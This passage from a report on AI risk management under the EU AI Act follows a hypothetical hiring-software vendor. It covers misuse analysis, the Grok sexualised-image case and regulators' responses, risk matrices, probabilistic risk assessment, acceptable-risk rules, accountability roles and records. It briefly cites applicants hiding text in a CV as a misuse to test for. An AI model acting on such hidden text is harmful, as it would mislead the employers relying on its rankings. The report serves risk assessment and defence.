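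Companies that build products on a foundation model can inherit its misuse risks. If the vendor's ranking used such a model, the institute would advise the vendor to start with the developer's information about misuse and add the risks specific to recruitment.

### What records of real misuse show

An organisation can use records of misuse to correct its early guesses. The clearest recent examples come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services.

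On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). People in the EU had seen millions of these adverts billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. But in the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest the findings.

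An entry such as "scam adverts" is too broad to help anyone design a control. A team that knows scammers imitate public figures can look for those imitations. Similarly, the vendor's engineers would have a better idea of what to test if an entry read "applicants may hide text in a CV" rather than "applicants may try to cheat".

X, formerly Twitter, had also underestimated a risk. In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item", because it judged that its controls were managing the risk (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). That rating is hard to reconcile with the events of the following winter.

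Records of misuse include only the cases that somebody noticed. For example, outsiders cannot count images that people make and never share. A rise in reported cases may therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, launched in July 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users discovered that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short request, and get back a sexualised version.

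The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) refers to news reports of millions of sexually explicit fakes of identifiable people. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that researchers found Grok was at one point generating well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour, mostly of women and children. Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

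This misuse was predictable. Six months before Grok Imagine's launch, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had listed sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images among the current harms from misuse.

However, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system. She also found that the reports treated protecting minors mainly as checking users' ages and controlling their access. An age check does little to protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. xAI did prepare a privacy impact assessment for Grok Imagine, but completed it only in March 2026, eight months after the launch, according to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*. The Canadian investigation found that the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks.

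Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*). By mid-January, X had said it was restricting picture editing. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation, and authorities in Canada and the EU opened their own.

| Regulator | Issue concerning risk assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
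|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Whether the companies considered harms to privacy before launch | Finished on 11 June: both companies broke privacy law |
| Ofcom | Whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content | Open |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed Grok's risks and reported on them before deployment | Open |

Of the three investigations, only the Canadian one has reached a conclusion. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that the tool launched without adequate safeguards, and recommended suspending it until they were in place. The companies made some changes but refused to suspend it. BNN Bloomberg quotes him as saying, "I can't force them to do it." Dufresne has no power to issue fines or binding orders.

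Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that its investigation could not extend to xAI, so the case concerns only the company that runs X. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promises a further update before the end of the year.

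The European Commission's question is the closest to misuse analysis. Its announcement of the case, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), refers to a platform's duty to send the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying features that critically affect the platform's risks. If the Commission finds that X breached this duty, the breach will have occurred before anyone made an illegal image.

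Article 9 of the AI Act would not have covered this case even if it had already applied, because generating images is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which takes effect at the start of December 2026. Under a ban, regulators do not have to show that the misuse was foreseeable. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, and the slow progress of the European cases partly supports her argument.

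### Where does foreseeability end?

Providers can fairly object that "reasonably foreseeable" sets no clear limit on the misuses they must consider, since nobody can list every misuse in advance and almost any misuse looks predictable afterwards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that anticipating misuse is especially hard for foundation models, because people use them in fields the developer never considered.

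The boundary between misuses that need analysis and those that don't is vague, but providers can use evidence to draw it. The 2021 CEN and CENELEC guidance points to past use of the same or similar products, information about accidents, and common knowledge of how people behave. If a misuse has already happened with a similar product, the provider should normally analyse it. If the team can imagine a misuse but finds no sign of it, a short note may be enough. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which responded to the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, suggested a related distinction between predictable risks and those that depend on context.

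Dated records also protect careful providers from being judged in hindsight. If the vendor had searched for cases of hidden text in 2026 and found none, it could use the record to show that its decision was reasonable at the time. Providers will still fail to foresee some misuse, which is one reason step (c) of Article 9(2) covers risks that emerge after release.

### Can the provider of a general tool police its users?

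A company with millions of users cannot examine everything they do. It may also argue that a user who makes an illegal image is to blame for it, just as the forger, not the pen maker, is to blame for a forged signature.

The user is to blame, but the provider can share the responsibility. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the Canadian findings that organisations may remain accountable when their AI systems enable foreseeable misuse of personal information. The regulators wanted to know whether X had considered the risks of a new feature before releasing it, and did not expect it to predict what each user would do. Unlike a pen maker, who has no control over what people write, xAI decided which requests Grok would carry out. Within weeks of the outcry, X promised to restrict picture editing, which also suggests that it could have set some limits earlier.

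The objection is stronger for models that anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back, so the analysis before release matters more. The AI Safety Institute also expects other organisations to help. For example, sites that host models can ban harmful uses and report evidence of them, and companies that build applications can add their own safeguards.

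Strict controls can also block legitimate uses. A filter that blocks all nudity would block a medical illustrator's work. If the vendor's software accepted only applications for open vacancies, the council could not test it on old applications, so the vendor might have to provide a separate test mode.

The vendor has less reason than xAI to say that it cannot police its users. Its product has one main purpose, and the vendor knows which organisations have bought it and can limit their use by contract. If a council suddenly loads the CVs of 300 current employees, the vendor can find out why.

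## How are risks estimated, and how much risk is acceptable?

Analysing hazards, rights and misuse gives the vendor a list of possible harms. It must then estimate how probable and severe each harm is, reduce the risks that are too high, and decide when it has done enough. Each way of estimating risk can mislead, and lawyers disagree about when a provider may stop reducing risks.

### Estimating by category

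The simplest method is to put each harm into a category such as "minor", "moderate" or "severe". *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for ranked categories because it may be impossible to measure how much psychological, financial and physical harms differ in severity. The council's staff could agree that repeated rejection is worse than a late reply without agreeing on how much worse.

Words like "rare" can hide disagreement, though. One recruiter may take "rare" to mean once a year, and another once in a thousand applications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, used a five-level severity scale but acknowledges that reaching a consensus on such a scale would take a separate study. The vendor can reduce the problem by defining "rare" as, say, fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. Even then, a category can hide progress. If "occasional" covers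 1% to 10%, a control that cuts an error rate from 10% to 5% leaves the category unchanged.

### What is wrong with risk matrices?

A *risk matrix* is a table with probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Matrices are quick to use and very common. However, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

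Suppose the vendor compares two faults in its application form. It treats a probability above 50% as high and a loss of more than five hours as severe. A fault that is high on one scale and low on the other gets a medium rating.

| Fault | Applicants affected | Time each one loses | Rating | Time lost per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form loses uploaded documents | 40% (low) | 4 hours (low) | Low | 160 hours |
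| The form logs people out | 60% (high) | 1 hour (low) | Medium | 60 hours |

The vendor would fix the logout fault first, although it wastes less than half as much time as the lost documents. The lost documents fall just short of both boundaries, so they count as a small problem in the matrix.

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Many organisations face this pattern because they work hardest to prevent severe harms.

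In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions could pass on in Canada. The calculated risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection in the "medium" category had a higher calculated risk than those in the "low" one. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only when the researchers added four artificial data points that fitted the pattern of the real data. The calculations relied on the researchers' own severity scores, so they were not a fully independent check. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

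Numbering the categories creates another problem. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, summarised by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that the ranking of risks can depend on whether a team numbers its categories upwards or downwards. Suppose that, on scales of 1 to 5, a rare disaster scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity, while a moderate fault scores 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so the fault ranks first. If the team reverses both scales, so that 1 is the worst score, the disaster scores 5 and 1 and the fault still scores 3 and 3. The products are unchanged, but a lower product now means a greater risk, so the disaster ranks first. The order changes because the team is multiplying ranks as if they were measurements, as with the risk priority number.

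Risk scores can still be hard to check when the formula includes more factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an AI developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64, using factors such as frequency, duration and detectability, but does not make clear how it scores each factor.

People can also misread a correctly completed matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on flood risk with 2,699 people. Each step on the likelihood scale stood for a fivefold increase. Labels that showed this, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people understand the matrix, but a matrix was not always clearer than a short paragraph of text. The council's managers should therefore print the actual probabilities on any matrix they present to elected councillors.

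### Estimating with numbers

Numerical estimates work best for harms that happen often enough to count. For example, the vendor can run thousands of sample applications through its system and measure how often it rejects a qualified applicant.

Rare harms leave much less data. Suppose the software sometimes fails to read applications that blind people prepared with a screen reader. The vendor tests 300 of these applications and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row.

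When data are scarce, organisations often ask experts for estimates. In the *Delphi method*, experts make estimates separately, see the group's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round version in which experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, which helps counter overconfidence. Modelling one type of ransomware attack this way required 50 estimates from each expert and took weeks or months.

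*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that experts can also overestimate the kind of failure that has recently been in the news. It describes Bayesian methods, which start from the experts' estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives. Suppose experts expect the screen-reader fault in 2% of applications, and the vendor gives their estimate the same weight as 100 tests, so that it counts as two failures in 100. After 300 real tests with no failures, the combined estimate is two in 400, or 0.5%. This result still depends on the weight given to the experts, so the vendor should record that choice.

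*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models can replace the expert panel. This would be much faster and cheaper, but ten simulated experts from one model may all make the same mistake. A simulated panel that estimates AI risks may also have the same blind spots as the system it is assessing.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment* breaks an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. The analysts used *fault trees*, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and *event trees*, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible results.

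Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted the method to general-purpose AI. Their assessors take these steps:

1. Search for hazards by going through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of interacting with the world, and the parts of life it could affect.
2. Describe each scenario as a chain of events that ends in harm.
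3. Place the harm in one of six severity levels.
4. Estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and combine them. The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion.
5. Record the evidence, the assumptions, and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong.
6. Compare estimates with other assessors, discuss large differences, and keep the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

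The vendor could apply the fourth step to the manager who uses the ranking to choose staff for dismissal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a manager tries this in a given year, a 50% chance that nobody stops it, and a 40% chance that someone then loses a job because of a wrong score. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of this harm each year.

Broad bands suit this kind of estimate, because a figure as precise as 2.13% could not be justified. But the method's last stage uses a risk matrix to convert severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The matrix has 54 cells, so it is finer than the vendor's four-cell version, but it can still put very different risks on the same level. The tool was an early version that had only begun user testing, so the paper explains how to make an assessment but does not show that the estimates are accurate.

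The multiplication can also give a badly wrong result if the steps tend to miss the same cases. Suppose an automatic check and a human reader each catch 90% of unfairly rejected applications. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1% that get past both. But if both look for visible career gaps, both will miss the applicant who listed an illness as "freelance work", and the true figure could be close to 10%.

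In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models assume that risk factors are independent of each other, usually without good reason. Modelling the connections is hard because their number grows quickly, from 10 possible pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Participants also warned that a detailed model built on thin data can seem more accurate than it is.

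Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several imperfect models. If their estimates of a risk differ but the same control would help most in every model, the organisation can still act. It can also vary its assumptions. If the chance that a manager tries to misuse the ranking could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the yearly risk runs from 0.2% to 6%. If the vendor would block staff CVs at either end of that range, it does not need a better estimate.

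The workshop was about catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI, where nobody can yet check the predictions against real disasters. Hiring errors are easier to check, because the council can take a random sample of rejected applications every year and count the mistakes.

### A worked example: two limits and two verdicts

Suppose the council's recruiters now read every application except those the system marks as unqualified. Of the 10,000 people who apply each year, 5,000 are qualified. The system wrongly screens out 4% of the 4,000 qualified applicants who have no career gap, and 10% of the 1,000 who have one.

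The system therefore wrongly rejects 160 people without a gap and 100 with one each year, or 260 in total. The error rate for people with gaps is 2.5 times the rate for everyone else. If both groups faced the 4% rate, the system would wrongly reject 40 people with gaps, so the higher rate leads to 60 additional wrongful rejections each year.

The vendor finds a design change that halves the error rate for people with gaps, from 10% to 5%. The total falls from 260 to 210, and the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25.

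Whether the improved system is acceptable depends on which limit the vendor sets. It would fail a maximum of 200 wrongly rejected people a year but pass a maximum ratio of 1.5.

The vendor could also improve the system's general accuracy, which might halve the error rate only for people without gaps. The table compares the options.

| Design | Rejected in error, no gap | Rejected in error, with gap | Total (limit 200) | Ratio of rates (limit 1.5) |
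|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 (4%) | 100 (10%) | 260: fails | 2.5: fails |
| Fewer errors for people with gaps | 160 (4%) | 50 (5%) | 210: fails | 1.25: passes |
| Fewer errors for people without gaps | 80 (2%) | 100 (10%) | 180: passes | 5: fails |
| Both changes | 80 (2%) | 50 (5%) | 130: passes | 2.5: fails |

A limit on the total would allow the vendor to help only the larger group and leave people with career gaps no better off. A limit on the ratio would not favour the system with both changes over the original design, because its ratio is no better, even though it harms the fewest people and leaves nobody worse off. The vendor could also meet the ratio limit by making the system worse for people without gaps. At an error rate of 8% for them and 10% for people with gaps, the ratio would be 1.25, but the system would wrongly reject 420 people.

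The vendor therefore needs to set both limits before testing, as Article 9(8) requires, and to rule out meeting the ratio limit by making more errors on everyone else. It also needs enough test data. If it tested 200 qualified applicants with gaps and the system wrongly rejected 10, the measured rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. Against a rate of 4% for everyone else, the ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 2.25, so this test could not show that the system met a limit of 1.5.

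### Why do warnings come last?

Article 9(5) puts design changes first, protective measures second, and information and training last. The vendor has already made a design change that cut the number of people with career gaps who are wrongly rejected from 100 to 50. As a protective measure, it could now send every rejected application with a career gap to a human reader. If the reader spotted 80% of the mistakes, 40 of those 50 people would get back into the process.

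If the vendor only put a warning in the manual instead, each extra thing a recruiter had to do would be another chance for the control to fail. Perhaps 80% of recruiters would read the warning, half of those would remember it during a busy week, and half of those would have time to reopen the rejected applications. The warning would then lead to action in only 20% of cases, and would help at most 10 of the 50 people.

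A warning also works differently when the user is not the person at risk. Someone who reads that a saw is dangerous can protect their own fingers, but the council's applicants never see the manual, and the recruiter loses nothing by ignoring it.

Only the council can decide how much time recruiters get, and it still needs to know the remaining error rates to decide sensibly. But a provider should not put a warning in the manual instead of removing a risk just because the warning is cheaper. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers of hiring systems, including why they could not reasonably eliminate each remaining risk.

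### When small risks add up

Suppose the vendor finds 20 faults, each of which gives a qualified applicant a 1% chance of wrongful rejection. Its limit is 1% per fault, so all 20 pass. If the faults are independent, a qualified applicant has an 82% chance of avoiding them all (0.99^20). The system would therefore wrongly reject about 18% of qualified applicants, or 900 people a year, even though every fault is within the limit.

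A risk matrix cannot show how low risks add up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that users cannot add several low risks together to make a medium one. Wisakanto and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because its summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios. This stops an average from hiding a serious risk, but 20 low risks would still be reported as low.

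The faults may also affect the same people. If all 20 affected the same 50 applicants, the overall rate would be only 1%, but those 50 might never get a council job. So besides checking each fault, the vendor should test the whole system on realistic applications and look at who is rejected repeatedly.

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 has one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk.

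### When may a provider stop reducing risk?

A provider can almost always do one more thing to reduce a risk. There are three main rules for deciding when to stop:

- **As far as technically feasible:** the provider makes every reduction that the technology allows, whatever it costs.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP):** the provider keeps going until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.
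- **Weighing costs and benefits:** the provider takes a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose the vendor could spend €20,000 on further retraining, which would spare another 10 people a year from wrongful rejection. It could also build a separate model for each type of job, which would cost €300,000 a year and spare five more. Suppose also that it values a lost chance at €1,500.

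| Rule | Retraining: costs €20,000, worth €15,000 | Separate models: cost €300,000, worth €7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| As far as technically feasible | Required | Required |
| ALARP | Required, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit | Not required, because the cost is 40 times the benefit |
| Weighing costs and benefits | Not required | Not required |

The third rule's result depends heavily on the vendor valuing a lost chance at €1,500. If the vendor valued it at €2,500, retraining would become worthwhile. ALARP also requires an estimate of the benefit, but a rough one is often enough, because ALARP excuses the vendor from taking a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

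Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's original proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this requirement was unworkable because it gave providers no stopping point, and that it would encourage them to hide their real reasons.

The evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs. Manufacturers then had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any analysis of costs in a separate document, which would have made it harder for inspectors to see how companies were still weighing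 costs.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, which considers the probability and severity of the harm, the cost of a precaution, and its effect on the product's usefulness. A surgical device that cuts tissue with electricity would be safer at very low power, but it would no longer work. Similarly, if the council's system made fewer mistakes than tired recruiters, a rule that made it too expensive to sell could leave applicants worse off. To keep the test cautious, they suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which would require providers to accept a greater imbalance between the cost and benefit of precautions as the risk grows.

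Their criticism addressed the draft, and lawmakers later changed the wording. The final Act requires reduction "as far as technically feasible", as the European Parliament had proposed, and limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably address. It omits the Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and its reference to involving experts and outside stakeholders. The changes therefore address part of the criticism, but the Act still gives no clear rule on cost.

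Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets the final Act as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). On this view, the vendor could decline to build the separate models. Teichmann also argues that acceptable risk should shrink over time. For example, if a new method could remove the career-gap penalty, a provider could no longer defend the penalty by saying that nobody knew how to fix it.

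This reading is sensible but not certain. Article 9(5) does not mention cost or gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which appears elsewhere in the Act, as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that interpretation for medical devices. However, the Act's references to "appropriate" measures and to risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce support some weighing of costs. Until a court or regulator settles this, a careful vendor would retrain the model and record why the separate models were grossly disproportionate.

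A risk can remain unacceptable even after an organisation has reduced it as far as it reasonably can. For example, if the best available design still rejected half of all disabled applicants, the vendor should not sell it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, proposes that a remaining risk is acceptable only if the organisation has reduced it as far as reasonably possible, can justify it publicly, and remains willing to revise its judgement.

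### Who should set the limits?

Under prEN 18228, providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The vendor could set a maximum of 200 wrongful rejections a year while a competitor set 500, and both might follow the standard if they could support their choices.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. The standard has to cover hiring, policing, education and many other uses, and no single number could fit them all. Even within hiring, 200 wrongful rejections would mean something different for a village council and a national employer. The provider also knows its product best. A fixed number could soon be out of date, and if methods improved, a company might stop at the official limit when it could easily do better.

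On the other hand, the vendor pays for the controls and the applicants suffer the harm, so the vendor has a reason to set a high limit on acceptable risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. They also doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or political legitimacy to decide how much interference with people's rights is acceptable.

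The draft's reference to the "state of the art" is only a partial safeguard, because CEN-CENELEC defines the term as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. If most vendors tolerate a penalty for career gaps, a new vendor could claim that its own is normal.

The case for flexibility is convincing for exact limits, but weaker for the choice of what to measure. Regulators could require every provider of a hiring system to report the system's total errors and the ratio between groups, without setting the same limit for all. They could also set minimum standards for particular uses, after consulting applicants, employers and trade unions. For similar reasons, Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended guidance from regulators and input from affected groups.

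Meanwhile, the council could write its own limits into the tender, such as a maximum ratio of 1.5, and ask each vendor for test results. A vendor that had set itself a looser limit would then have to improve its system or lose the contract.

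## Who is responsible, and what must be written down?

A limit of 200 wrongful rejections a year protects applicants only if someone at the vendor has the authority to hold back a system that exceeds it. Outsiders also need a way to check what that person decided. The EU AI Act lets providers choose the person, but requires them to put the choice in writing.

### Roles inside the provider

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. The current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 17*), lists 13 things the quality management system must cover. Most are procedures, such as those for testing, managing data and reporting serious incidents. The seventh is the risk management system from Article 9. The last is an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other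 staff for every item on the list, so a policy that makes "the company" responsible for testing would not be enough.

Clause 5.3 of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 turns this into specific assignments:

- Top management gives someone the responsibility and authority to make sure that the risk management system addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- One specific role oversees the risk management system and approves risk controls.
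- The provider defines who can make decisions about each AI system, and which roles others must consult or inform.
- The provider may outsource tasks, but it remains responsible for making sure that the work meets the requirements.

If the vendor pays a testing firm to look for a career-gap penalty, and the firm tests only obvious gaps, the vendor is still responsible for the penalty the firm missed.

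The published standard may differ in detail from the October draft. *BS EN 18286:2026*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, confirms that the final text covers roles, responsibilities, authorities and competence. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli's slides for a July 2026 BSI webinar, *EN 18286* (2026), refer to clauses such as 8.9.3 and 9.7, which are not in the October draft, so the committee evidently rearranged some of the later clauses. The slides still list clauses 5.1 to 5.3, but their wording may have changed.

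Article 17 lets providers scale their quality management system to their size, as long as the level of protection stays the same. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies set up this system in a simplified way, which only the very smallest could do before. A vendor with 12 employees might describe its roles on a single page.

### The three lines model

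The *three lines model* is a common way to divide this work, especially in banks. The first line is responsible for managing the risk, the second challenges the first, and the third audits both. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes the model.

| Line | Main job | At the vendor | At the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Own the risk and operate the controls | Head of product and the engineers | HR manager and recruiters |
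| Second | Advise the first line and challenge its decisions | Head of risk and a discrimination lawyer | Data protection officer and legal team |
| Third | Audit the other two and report to the board or its equivalent | An internal or hired auditor | Internal audit team |

Suppose the vendor's engineers want to release the redesigned ranking because it wrongly rejected only 10 of 200 qualified test applicants with career gaps. The head of risk replies that 200 applications are too few to show that the system meets the limit, so the engineers run a larger test. A year later, an auditor checks whether the engineers acted on such objections and whether the head of risk should have raised others.

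The main argument for the model in AI companies is that product teams have a reason to release products, as practitioners told Rismani and colleagues. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date can more easily ask for another test. The model also helps to expose gaps. For example, the engineers and the lawyer may each think the other checks for discrimination, and a list of who covers each risk would reveal this. The board also hears about the system from someone other than the people who built it.

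There are also good arguments against this model. The people who understand a new AI system best are usually those who built it, so the second line may lack the knowledge to challenge them. An annual audit may come several versions too late. With three groups checking, each may assume that another has found the problem. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, because it blurred responsibilities and because risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people doing the deals.

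Banks had the right roles on their organisation charts, so an AI company should focus less on its chart than on whether the head of risk can delay a release. A company with 12 employees can't staff three separate lines, and the Institute's 2020 version of the model allows the first two to overlap. A small vendor could instead require that nobody approves their own work, and pay an outside auditor for a few days a year.

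The AI Act does not require three lines of defence. Clause 5.3 of the October draft does not even require the person who approves risk controls to be independent of the product team. A vendor could therefore have its head of product approve them, although this would remove the most useful check.

### What competence and independence require

The draft standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve the intended results. The provider must work out what competence each role needs, make sure people have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. It must also have access to people who understand the system's purpose and the legal requirements, including those on fundamental rights. These people can come from outside the company.

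The hiring system requires knowledge of statistics, recruitment, discrimination law and accessibility for disabled people. Hardly anyone has all four, so the vendor will need several people. A certificate from a one-day course in AI ethics would be poor evidence that someone can be head of risk. The vendor would learn more by showing candidates the test on 200 applicants and seeing whether they notice that it is too small.

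Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can see that a ranking is wrong but needs a manager's permission to overrule it does not have the necessary authority.

To be independent, the head of risk should report to someone other than the head of product, see the raw test results, and be able to postpone a release. The chief executive may still overrule the head of risk, but the record should then include both opinions and the reason for the decision.

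People outside these roles may notice problems first. The CEN-CENELEC draft describes a channel for reporting concerns, open to contractors as well as employees, with confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. However, it says only that a provider "can" set one up, not that it "shall", which is the word standards use for requirements. A provider could therefore conform to the draft without one.

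### From model developer to vendor to council

Responsibility is harder to trace when several organisations contribute to one system. Suppose the vendor builds its ranking on a language model from another company. The vendor is the provider of the hiring system, so it has to meet the requirements for the whole product, including those that cover risks from the model.

The vendor will need the model developer's help. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* currently requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the vendor will receive. The vendor might ask how the developer tested the model for discrimination, and require a month's notice before the model changes. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers, which would help small vendors with little bargaining power.

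The rule does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If the vendor uses a free and open-source program to extract dates from CVs, the program's developers do not have to make an agreement with the vendor, and the vendor has to find any errors itself. The draft quality standard also requires the vendor to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, and keep control of what they supply. These checks should be stricter where a supplier's mistake could do more harm.

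One gap remains if the vendor makes small changes to the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a company can modify a general-purpose model without becoming the provider of a new one, and that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must then make sure the changes comply. The model's documentation might therefore go out of date. The contract can fill this gap by requiring the vendor to record its own changes.

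The council is normally a deployer, as employers usually are. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* warns employers that they can become providers, and Article 25 lists three ways this can happen.

| What the deployer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The council renames the ranking "CityShortlist" |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The council retrains the ranking on its own past shortlists |
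| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The council uses a general chatbot to rank applicants |

The council would then have all of a provider's duties, including those in Articles 9 and 17. The original company would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

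However, a company that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to cooperate or hand over its documentation. One sentence in a chatbot's terms could therefore leave the council with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them. The council should check the terms before anyone uses a chatbot to rank applicants.

The answer is less clear if a manager uses the ranking to choose staff for dismissal. The third route does not apply, because the ranking is already a high-risk system. The second requires a substantial modification, and the manager has only loaded different CVs. A regulator could argue that the new purpose is itself a modification, since the Act's definition includes changes that alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. But the definition also refers to a change "to an AI system", and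 the software is the same. Either way, the council would break its separate duty under Article 26 to follow the system's instructions for use.

### What each record is for

CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft defines a record as a document that states results or gives evidence of activities. A plan comes before the work. In ISO 14971, which the draft follows closely, the plan sets out who does what, the criteria for acceptable risk, and how the company will check its controls. The *risk management file* is the full set of records and other documents that the work produces, including the test plan. It can consist of links to documents stored elsewhere, as long as someone can trace each hazard to its analysis, controls and test results.

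| Document | What it is for | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | To fix tasks, roles and limits before the work starts | The provider's staff; authorities on request | At least the system's lifetime, under the draft of EN 18286 |
| Risk management file | To show what the provider found, decided and tested | The provider's staff; authorities on request | At least the system's lifetime, under the same draft |
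| Technical documentation | To demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements | Authorities and, for some systems, an outside assessor | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service (Article 18) |
| Instructions for use | To tell deployers how to use the system safely | Deployers | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
| FRIA | To assess how the deployer's own use could affect people's rights | The deployer; the market surveillance authority receives the results | Article 27 sets no period |
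| Safety case | To argue from evidence that the system is acceptably safe | Anyone the provider chooses, since the Act does not require one | No period in the Act |

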